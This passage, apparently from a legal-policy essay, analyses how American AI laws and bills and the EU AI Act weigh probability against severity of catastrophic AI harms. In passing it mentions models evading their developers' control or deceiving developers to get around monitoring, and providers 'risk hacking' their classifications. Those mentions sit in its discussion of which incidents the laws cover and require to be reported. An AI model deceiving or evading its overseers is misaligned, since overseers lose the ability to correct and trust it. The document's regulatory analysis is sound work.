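The larger difficulty is that negligence law makes people pay only after the harm, and a company worth $50 billion can't pay $100 trillion. In scenario D, its expected loss is at most 0.001 percent of $50 billion, or $500,000 a year, while the Hand formula would require it to spend up to $1 billion. A company that cared only about its own money would therefore underspend by a factor of 2,000. In scenario E, the company wouldn't be sued at all, because no one would survive to sue it.

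### "Unreasonable risk" in statutes

Congress has written a similar balance into safety statutes by authorizing agencies to act against an "unreasonable risk". In *Forester v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1977), a case about bicycle standards, the D.C. Circuit compared the phrase to the balancing test in tort law. The commission could regulate if the severity of an injury, weighted by its likelihood, outweighed the burden on manufacturers and consumers.

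A very unlikely harm can be an unreasonable risk, but a court may find that preventing a likely one costs too much. The EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989 under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The judges objected that the EPA had not shown that less burdensome rules would fail. They also objected that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved. Nakayama (1992) cites a press report in which environmentalists took the decision as proof that the Act couldn't control chemicals.

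In 2016 Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act to require the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering costs. The agency considers costs only when it chooses what to do about the risk. This order is an advantage for an unlikely catastrophe because an agency can establish that the risk is serious enough to address before anyone argues about the cost of a particular rule.

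### Stopping an activity

Judges are more reluctant to act on small probabilities when someone asks them to stop an activity. In *Reserve Mining* the court agreed that the waste endangered health, but because the risk was somewhat remote, it gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping. The EPA phased down lead in gasoline instead of banning it at once. In both cases the severity of the harm helped to justify acting, and the uncertainty helped to determine how drastic the action was.

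In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued under NEPA to stop American participation in the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider near Geneva, because they feared that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The trial judge dismissed the case because the American contribution was too small to be a major federal action. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit affirmed, holding that Sancho had no right to sue because he had shown only a speculative fear and no credible threat of harm. The appeals judges did not weigh the low probability against the 6 billion deaths that would follow. The rules on who may sue in federal court can therefore act as a probability floor even when the statute has none, though they don't prevent an agency from acting on its own.

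The reciprocal reading also depends on the words of the statute. Wright contrasted "endanger" with the Clean Air Act's phrase "adverse effect", which he took to require actual harm. He thought it mattered that Congress had not written "clearly endanger" or "imminent and substantial endangerment". Four years later, the Supreme Court's benzene decision read a different statute to require significant risk. In 2009 Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* warned that if courts demanded similar numbers for climate rules, agencies would face the choice Marshall had described in his benzene dissent, between inaction and false precision.

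Agencies now have less control over how courts read such words. Wright gave the EPA's interpretation "great deference", although he also thought it correct. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges have had to find the best reading of a statute themselves. An agency that wants to act on a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe will have to persuade judges that Congress allowed it. The word "endanger" gives the agency a good argument because of *Ethyl* and the 1977 amendments. Words such as "material" or "imminent" in an AI bill would give the agency's opponents a good argument, and a stated minimum of 1 percent would prevent judges from accepting a lower probability, however severe the harm.

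## Whether American AI laws and bills set a minimum probability

None of the main American laws and bills on frontier AI sets a numerical minimum probability. They use words such as "foreseeable", "material", "unreasonable" and "imminent", and a court would have to decide what probability each one requires. They are far more exact about severity. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the American bills all set high thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

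### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

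Some of these limits don't depend on probability. If a model helped 30 unrelated people make poison gas and each killed five others, it would have contributed to 150 deaths, but no single incident would be close to the minimum severity.

"Foreseeable" is a term from negligence law, where it sets a low bar and mainly excludes far-fetched harms. In the cricket case, the House of Lords accepted that the injury was foreseeable even though it was very unlikely. A developer would have trouble arguing that AI-assisted biological weapons are far-fetched as a category, since the legislature named them in the statute. The developer could still argue that a particular route to disaster with a particular model was too remote, much as the EPA argued in 2026 that a long causal chain makes a danger harder to anticipate.

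"Material" is harder to interpret, and its meaning matters more. It could mean that the chance of harm has to be more than slight. SB 53 would then set a minimum probability, though nobody could say whether it was one in a hundred or one in a million. The law would not cover a harm less likely than that minimum, no matter how many people it might kill.

"Material" could also mean that a risk is important enough for a reasonable person to want to know about it, as it does in securities law. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court considered whether a company had misled investors by denying merger talks that might have come to nothing. It held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on balancing its probability against its magnitude. If SB 53 uses the word this way, the law applies a reciprocal test to every harm above the severity floor. Invented scenario D, a one-in-100,000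 yearly chance of 10 million deaths, would almost certainly be material on this reading but might well not be on the other.

The rest of SB 53 somewhat supports the securities-law reading. It refers to developers' "materially false" statements and to models that "materially contribute" to harm, and in both phrases the word means important, not likely. Most of the law's duties also concern disclosure, as in securities law. The best counterargument is that a risk of more than 50 deaths always seems important, so "material" would add nothing unless it excluded small probabilities. But a balancing test would also exclude some risks, such as a one-in-a-billion chance of 51 deaths.

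Lawmakers seem to have thought mostly about severity. An official analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), opens with a summary that describes catastrophic risks only by the number of deaths or the amount of damage. The summary omits the words "foreseeable" and "material", which appear in the full definition a page later, but this is only weak evidence of what the legislature meant.

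### Thresholds that companies write for themselves

SB 53 leaves companies to set the thresholds they use in practice, so courts may rarely need to decide what "material" means. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The word "could" helps cover unlikely disasters, because a developer has to look for capabilities that might create a material risk before anyone knows whether they do.

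But the law doesn't prescribe a standard for the framework. According to the Assembly committee, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage these risks. A company could therefore ignore any scenario with a probability below 1 percent and still comply, as long as it described that policy truthfully.

The penalties may encourage developers to write narrow frameworks. A developer that departs from its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so promising to examine unlikely disasters creates a legal duty that a less ambitious competitor avoids. But the frameworks are public, so researchers and journalists can see where each company has set its limits and criticize those that leave out too much.

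### Where SB 53 adds further conditions

SB 53 protects employees who warn the authorities about a danger, but only if the danger is "specific and substantial" and results from a catastrophic risk, which must be foreseeable and material.

The word "specific" could be a serious obstacle for warnings about unlikely catastrophes. An engineer might have good evidence that a model deceives its developer but be unable to describe how more than 50 people would die. "Substantial" raises the same question as "material", and a judge might decide that it adds nothing, but an employee considering speaking up can't be sure of that beforehand.

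Other parts of the whistleblower rules are less strict. An employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, and the rules separately protect reports that a company has broken SB 53's disclosure requirements. California's *Labor Code section 1107*, which defines the whistleblower terms, also applies the definition of catastrophic risk to foundation models, including those below the computing threshold. But the section covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and late amendments removed contractors.

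The reporting rules for those incidents leave out most near misses. The theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same is true if a developer loses control of a model. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that behavior can be reportable before anyone is hurt, but only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Assembly committee lists the actual-harm requirement among the changes lawmakers made in response to opponents.

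This is a poor rule for learning about tail risks. When a type of disaster has never happened, near misses are some of the best evidence of how likely it is. A regulator who hears that ten models were stolen and nobody was hurt knows much more about the risk than one who hears nothing.

Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". The 24-hour rule has no 50-person minimum, so a risk to one person is enough.

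### Unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and New York's first bill

California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden a company to release a covered model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included weapons that caused mass casualties and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage.

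"Unreasonable" doesn't set a fixed minimum probability. As in the bicycle case, *Forester*, a judge could weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. A one-in-100,000 chance of a mass killing might be unreasonable if the company could remove it with a week of work, while a larger chance might be reasonable if nobody knew how to reduce it and the model was very useful. Of all these texts, SB 1047 came closest to applying a reciprocal test to the decision to release a model. But a company would have had to guess how a judge would weigh these factors, with a product worth billions of dollars at stake.

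A government can avoid estimating small probabilities by waiting for harm and then punishing it. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, quotes a document attributed to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The document recommended "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" and holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. The final version of SB 1047 moved partway toward this approach by reserving its largest penalties for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. However, deterrence works badly for the largest harms because no company could pay for them.

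New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, contained a similar release ban. It prohibited deployment that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with a severity floor of 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that replaced most of the text with California's. The amended Act refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of harm to more than 50 people and has no release ban. New York therefore halved the severity floor but gave up the power to stop a dangerous release, which is a bad trade for anyone worried about catastrophes that would kill millions, because those would have met either floor.

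Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that two federal proposals would override all three state laws. If Congress passes either one, the federal wording will matter more than California's.

### The FRONTIER Act's two steps

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill copies most of the definition in California's SB 53, including "foreseeable and material" and both severity figures. It adds help with cyber weapons to the list of harms, and it counts any assistance with a weapon that isn't publicly available, whereas SB 53 requires expert-level assistance.

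The bill then adds a test that California doesn't have. The largest developers must hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator with a federal license, to judge whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. That level is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the "probability and magnitude" of both. One natural way to apply this is

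value of benefits > sum over all catastrophic harms of (probability × value of harm)

although the bill doesn't require anyone to multiply. Scenarios C and D would count equally in this sum, because their expected deaths are the same.

The order of the steps could undo this. "Catastrophic risk" is defined to include only foreseeable and material risks, so the evaluator weighs only risks that have already met that test. If "material" required a yearly probability of at least 0.01 percent, the evaluator would never weigh D. If the word had its securities-law meaning, the two steps would be consistent.

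The test is also weak because it compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm. Suppose a model brings $100 billion a year in benefits and carries an expected $1 billion in catastrophic harm. It passes, even if the developer could remove half of that harm for $1 million. The Hand formula would require the safeguard, because it compares the cost of each precaution with the expected harm that precaution would prevent. Under the bill's test, a very useful model could carry a considerable chance of catastrophe, and its developer would have no duty to reduce it further.

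The bill also does not expressly ban releasing a model that fails the test. The evaluator reports the failure to the Commerce Department and recommends corrections, and the developer must explain within 14 days what it has done or will do about them. The developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report. These steps put pressure on the company, but the bill's direct power to stop a model depends on a different word.

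The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting rules are better suited to unlikely catastrophes than SB 53's. The Act counts stolen weights and loss of control as critical safety incidents even if nobody is hurt, and it requires the developer to report them within 72 hours.

### What "imminent" adds

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary determination. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, after which the Secretary can renew it based on a new finding.

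"Imminent" is usually a word about time, but it can also raise the required probability. If it means that the harm itself must be likely to happen soon, hardly any tail risk would qualify. The chance of a harm within the 45 days of a provisional order is about an eighth of its yearly chance:

| Invented scenario | Deaths | Chance in a year | Chance in 45 days | Expected deaths in 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
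| B | 100 | 2% | 1 in 400 | 0.25 |
| C | 100,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 8,100 | 12 |
| D | 10 million | 0.001% | 1 in 810,000 | 12 |

A government that waited for any of these harms to become likely within weeks would probably never act. That could be a mistake, because C and D each carry almost 50 times the expected deaths of B over the same 45 days (last column).

The bill's definition allows a broader reading, because "present or impending" describes the risk and not the harm. A loaded gun in a nursery is a present risk even if it probably won't go off this week. The Supreme Court read federal waste law similarly in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), holding that an imminent danger must exist now, although its effects may come later. On this reading, a model that is already in use and has a small chance of causing a catastrophe presents an imminent risk. But "imminent" would then exclude very little,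 since almost every risk from a released model is present. A judge might look for a stricter meaning so that the word has some effect.

A third possible meaning of "imminent" comes from two older safety laws and depends on whether slower procedures would come too late. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a court can stop a practice that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before OSHA could remove the danger through normal enforcement. The Toxic Substances Control Act treats a chemical risk as imminent if serious injury is likely before an ordinary rule could take effect.

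That approach suits some AI decisions. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no later order can retrieve the copies. The last chance to prevent harm is therefore before publication, even if the harm might be years away. But the chemical law requires that the injury be "likely", and the workplace law requires that someone could "reasonably" expect it. Neither standard clearly covers a one-in-100,000 chance of mass death.

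### The Anthropic draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In its June framework, Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government block or delay deployments that pose catastrophic risks, Quartz (2026) reported. The risks it named were biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI development.

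Anthropic's leaked draft bill was narrower. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that it would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. The harm would also have to reach California's thresholds of more than 50 people harmed or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Chronicle, likewise describes a model that would "imminently risk" harm on that scale.

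The Anthropic draft's procedure would make its test harder to meet. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards, and a court can set aside a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Under the Anthropic draft, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court before a model could be blocked. Hashim adds that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public.

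Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. This omission could decide a case about an unlikely catastrophe. A blocking order would immediately and certainly harm customers, who would lose a product they use every day, while its benefit would be a small reduction in the chance of something terrible. A judge who had to consider the harm to customers but could ignore that benefit would nearly always leave the model in use. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make court orders restricting the development of frontier models harder to get than they are under existing law.

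Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics a few days later (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). He wrote that the company wanted courts to be able to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for workplace and chemical hazards, and that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the risk threshold came directly from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold. Anthropic also promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws. In December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had not read the draft and that the team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, 2026).

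Cimino's point about California law holds for the severity figures but doesn't explain the draft's imminence requirement. SB 53 uses the word "imminent" to set how quickly a developer must report an incident, not to define catastrophic risk. The draft applies the word to the power to stop a model, where it does much more to exclude unlikely harms than it does in a reporting deadline.

Mowshowitz objects to the comparison with workplace safety because factories and chemicals pose ordinary dangers that officials can weigh against benefits, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Even under the workplace law, a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the employer. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing about it, with a quick challenge in court afterward.

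There is still a good case for an imminence test, based on the same worry about unlimited power as the benzene decision. If a foreseeable risk were enough, Commerce could stop almost any capable model, and it could threaten to do so whenever a company displeased the administration. Mowshowitz also takes this danger seriously, especially the abuse of threats. Suspending a model can also immediately harm people who rely on it for medical research or for defending computer networks. An emergency power skips some of the usual safeguards against official mistakes, which is easiest to justify when there is no time for them. Evaluators and regulators can deal with slower risks through testing and ordinary rules.

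That argument holds only if an ordinary procedure can stop a model. When a hazard isn't urgent enough for a court order, OSHA can still set a binding exposure limit. According to Hashim, the Anthropic draft would never let Commerce decide what counts as a safe model, and it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. If a model carried a serious but not imminent risk, there might be no one who could stop it until the risk became imminent, and by then it could be too late. The FRONTIER Act has a milder form of the same problem, because its evaluators can recommend corrections for risks that aren't imminent, but the bill doesn't expressly forbid releasing a model with those risks.

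### The June 2026 export-control action

The federal government had already stopped two models without a catastrophic-risk law. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

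The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports to protect national security and foreign policy, and it sets no minimum death toll or probability. Under the department's regulations, officials can tell a company that it needs a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an export in a weapons program or for certain military purposes. The Act also exempts these decisions from most of the court review that other agency actions face. The department therefore doesn't have to convince a judge that a catastrophe is likely, or explain publicly how likely it thinks one is.

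A law this flexible can cover very unlikely catastrophes, but also risks that are neither likely nor serious. Mowshowitz supports a power to stop models quickly, but calls the June action "terrible" and ad hoc and argues that it permanently damaged relations with American allies. The June action is the best available evidence for Anthropic's worry about abuse, but it is also evidence that the government may want to stop a model before an imminence test could be met.

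Both federal proposals would limit such actions, but it is uncertain how far. The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Read literally, the act would oddly still let an official use export controls if they thought a risk was serious but not imminent. According to Stanciuc, the Anthropic draft would bar other agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it would not replace export controls or other national security powers.

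### Which tests are conjunctive

Every law and bill here except export controls sets a minimum severity. Whether a test is conjunctive therefore depends on whether its wording about likelihood also sets a minimum probability.

| Law or bill | Words about probability | Severity floor | What the threshold triggers | Likely form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, main duties | "Foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Published framework and risk assessments | Reciprocal above the severity floor, or conjunctive with a low probability floor |
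| SB 53, whistleblowers | "Specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk | Same | Protection from retaliation | Probably conjunctive |
| SB 53, urgent reports | "Imminent risk" after a critical safety incident | One death or serious physical injury | Report within 24 hours | Conjunctive, with a very low severity floor |
| RAISE Act, as amended | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Same as SB 53's main duties | Disclosure and incident reports | Same as SB 53's main duties |
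| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Unreasonable risk" | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million in damage | Ban on release | Reciprocal above the severity floor |
| FRONTIER Act, evaluations | "Foreseeable and material", then "probability and magnitude" | Same as SB 53's main duties | Outside evaluation and recommended corrections | Weighing of risks and benefits, possibly after a probability floor |
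| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | "Present or impending" catastrophic risk | Same | Suspension or restriction of a model | Conjunctive if the harm must be likely soon |
| Anthropic draft | "Foreseeable" and "imminent" | Same | Court order blocking a model | Conjunctive |
| Export controls | No minimum | None | License requirement | Officials' discretion |

The Anthropic draft most clearly requires both high probability and high severity, and this test would have a large effect on how unlikely catastrophes are treated because it controls the power to stop a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act probably exclude far less. Even if "material" sets a minimum probability in those laws, nothing in them suggests that it is as high as 1 percent.

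A low minimum probability adds little burden to a disclosure duty. A developer that examines a scenario that turns out to be impossible wastes some staff time and a few pages of its report, but if the law lets it skip a real one, people outside the company may not find out until people die. A legislature could therefore drop "material" from a disclosure law and require developers to describe any credible route to mass death, whatever its probability.

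A power to stop a model needs a stricter limit, because using it wrongly can cost billions of dollars and deprive people of something useful. A mistaken order does less harm if it is narrower. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict particular users or uses, or allow a model to keep running with specified safeguards, but it requires the same finding of imminent catastrophic risk for these orders as for a full shutdown. A risk too remote to justify a shutdown may therefore be too remote for the Secretary to order even an inexpensive safeguard.

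## How the EU AI Act combines probability and severity

American laws and bills on frontier AI define severity with a number but describe probability with words such as "material". The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets no number for either. Article 3(2) defines risk as "the combination" of probability and severity, but the Act doesn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, has never published a method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in its later guidelines.

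The gap matters because the Act imposes more duties on riskier systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans some uses of AI, classes others as high-risk (such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications) and sets no rules for most. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which prompt most worries about catastrophe.

### Three readings of "combination"

The most obvious reading is that the Act measures risk as expected harm, which Gasiola and colleagues call expected risk. In their view, this reading overlooks extreme but improbable harms and can't explain some of the Act's choices. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. The intrusion on the worker may be just as serious in both cases, so the system's purpose must also matter.

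The Act can be read as a balancing exercise with four inputs: the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, how much a rule would reduce the risk, and the cost of that rule to companies and regulators. The regulator then picks the lightest classification that leaves an acceptable balance. This resembles the Hand formula from negligence law and, like that formula, is hard to apply when probabilities can't be estimated. It can also still overlook unlikely catastrophes, because two of the four inputs are measured as expected risk.

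Severity is also hard to measure when the harm is to a right. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent abroad, but nobody has a monetary value for democracy or the rule of law. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms on a coarse scale, such as low, medium, high and very high. A regulator can't multiply a probability by "very high", though, and the top category, like a fixed severity floor, doesn't distinguish a large accident from human extinction.

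The remaining reading takes one factor before the other. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the order changes which systems count as high-risk. With two fixed cutoffs it wouldn't, because a harm has to pass both either way. The order matters if the regulator applies a hard cutoff at the first step and weighs both factors at the second. Suppose the second step covers anything with at least one expected death a year:

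severity-first: S ≥ 50, then p × S ≥ 1

probability-first: p ≥ 1%, then p × S ≥ 1

Of the five invented scenarios, the severity-first version covers B, C, D and E, including the one-in-a-billion chance of human extinction. The probability-first version covers only B. It drops C, D and E at the first step, so nobody calculates how many deaths to expect from them.

### Whether the Act puts severity first

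Gasiola and colleagues conclude that the Act implicitly puts severity first. Their main evidence is Article 5, which lists banned practices. It bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, and the ban doesn't depend on how likely harm is. A test based only on probability multiplied by severity would allow a severe intrusion if its probability were low enough. Where Article 5 mentions probability, Gasiola and colleagues treat it as a secondary check.

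The facial-recognition ban can't show how the Act treats a one-in-a-million harm, because the harm it targets is nearly certain. A camera that scans every face in a crowd intrudes on people's privacy whenever it runs, so legislators had little reason to mention probability.

The bans on uncertain harms are a better test, and they contain a probability floor. Article 5(1)(b) forbids a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities if it "causes or is reasonably likely to cause" someone significant harm. This threshold is conjunctive because the harm must be both significant and at least reasonably likely. A system with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a death would probably fall outside the ban.

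The newest ban has a similar structure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, the ban on selling it applies only when such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. These harms are severe, but an output that no one can reproduce doesn't trigger the ban on selling such a system.

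Article 6(3) fits the severity-first reading better. Legislators chose the high-risk uses in Annex III by how badly those uses could affect people. Article 6(3) then lets a provider exempt its own system if the system poses no significant risk of harm. Gasiola and colleagues think a low probability of harm can justify this exemption. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology laws, reproduces a draft that defined "significant" by the risk's "severity, intensity, probability of occurrence, and duration of its effects", but the final Act doesn't define the word. Instead, it lists four conditions for the exemption, which describe the system's job (a narrow procedural task, for example) and don't mention probability.

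Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III if its risk is equivalent to or greater than that of the uses already listed. The test compares overall risk, so a less likely but more severe harm could meet it. In practice, this will add few catastrophic risks, because the Commission can add uses only within areas that Annex III already covers, such as employment and law enforcement.

The severity-first reading describes the order in which the Act usually takes the two factors, but a low probability can still decide the result. Gasiola and colleagues themselves accept that a very low probability could move even a very severe harm down a level, from prohibited to high-risk.

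### Which event the probability describes

Gasiola and colleagues argue that a probability means little until someone specifies the event. Their example is a forecast of a 40 percent chance of rain. It can mean that rain will fall at some point on four out of ten days like this one, or that rain will fall for 40 percent of today, in which case people will almost certainly need an umbrella. The Act refers to the probability of "an occurrence of harm" but doesn't specify whether this means harm in one conversation, to one user or anywhere in a year.

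Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-100-million chance of causing a serious injury in any one conversation, and a million people each have 1,000 conversations with it a year. If the conversations are independent:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One conversation causes a serious injury | 1 in 100 million |
| One user's conversations cause a serious injury during the year | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Some user's conversations cause a serious injury during the year | 99.995% |

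A probability floor of one in a million would exclude the chatbot on the first row and include it on the other two. Expected harm depends less on which row is used. A billion conversations a year, each with a one in 100 million chance of injury, produce ten expected injuries a year, and dividing the year into smaller events doesn't change that total, as long as the limit is also yearly.

The choice matters even more for a catastrophe, because a single successful attempt can cause one. If one user in 50 million is planning a biological attack, the chance that a random conversation contributes to it is tiny. A regulator needs to know the chance that any user succeeds within a year.

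### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues use "risk hacking" to mean choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives a system a lighter classification. One way is to pick the per-conversation figure. Another is to estimate the probability from past observations alone. A provider that has never observed a harm can then report a probability of zero, which makes the calculated risk zero however severe the harm would be. This rewards providers for collecting little data, because they are then less likely to see anything go wrong.

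Statisticians have better ways to interpret a clean record. One is the Bayesian approach of starting with a guess about the probability and updating it as results come in. Another is to report an upper limit, the highest probability still reasonably consistent with the results. The table shows the estimates for a provider whose independent tests have found no harm. The Bayesian column assumes that every probability was equally plausible at the start.

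| Tests without harm | Observed rate | Bayesian estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0 | 1 in a million | 3 in a million |

If the regulator uses the observed rate, 100 tests can give the provider as good a result as a million. If the regulator used the upper limit, the provider would have to run more tests to get a lower number, so it would have a reason to test more. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations rather than recommending a single method. A regulator could then at least see how much the answer depends on the interpretation.

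None of these methods works well for a one-off disaster. Gasiola and colleagues include the use of AI to make a biological weapon among the events too rare or too far in the future to measure. If each year of one model's use counted as a test, the upper limit would not fall below 1 percent until the industry had gone about 300 model-years without a catastrophe. Until then, a regulator with a 1 percent floor would flag every model if it used the upper limit and none if it used the observed rate. For a more useful estimate, it would have to assess the probability of each step that leads to a disaster.

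The 2026 amendments also made risk hacking harder for outsiders to spot. A provider that exempts its system under Article 6(3) must enter it in an EU database. The earlier wording, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, but the European Union deleted that requirement. The provider still has to name the condition it relies on and keep an assessment that national authorities can request, but the public can no longer read its reasons in the database.

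### Systemic risk from general-purpose models

Annex III sorts systems by their intended use, so it might not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen. The Act deals with such models through the idea of systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

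The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no minimum probability or death toll. Its only words about likelihood are "reasonably foreseeable". This resembles California's wording, "foreseeable and material", but omits "material", the more troublesome word. An unlikely catastrophe can therefore be a systemic risk if people can reasonably foresee it.

The stricter limit is on capability. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so a danger that much weaker models also pose may not qualify, however severe it is. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code want the Commission to enforce this limit. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the rules for about 5 to 15 companies and warn that the Act's computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds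 of models.

### What the Code of Practice requires

That safety code is part of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the Act, though following it isn't conclusive proof. A company that signs has to identify and estimate the systemic risks from its model, and decide whether they are acceptable, before releasing it.

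The identification step has no probability floor for the harms people fear most. Every signatory must consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

A company must assess loss of control even if it considers the chance remote. For other risks, the code lists features that should inform the company's judgment, including whether the harm could happen quickly, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a few people could cause disproportionate damage. The list doesn't include low probability as a reason to ignore a risk.

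The company must next estimate the probability and severity of each risk, using numbers, words or a mixture. One of the code's examples is a table entry that reads "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", which fairly describes a tail risk. But the provisions on estimating and accepting risk don't prescribe what a company should do about such an entry. "Unlikely" could also cover both a 5 percent chance and a one-in-100,000 chance, and that difference may determine whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

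The company decides whether a risk is acceptable mainly by looking at what the model can do. For each of the four risks, it must define measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it must add a safety margin, for example because tests may miss some of the model's capabilities. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company can't proceed until it is, which may require restricting the model or withdrawing it from sale.

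Capability tiers can require safeguards against an unlikely catastrophe even if no one knows its probability. Suppose a company sets a tier at the point where its model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. Reaching that tier triggers the same safeguards whether the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

However, the code allows companies to build risk estimates into their tiers. A company could write its own conjunctive threshold by deciding that the virus-making capability is unacceptable only if the yearly chance of an attack exceeds 1 percent. It would have to justify that choice, but the rules on acceptance don't expressly forbid it.

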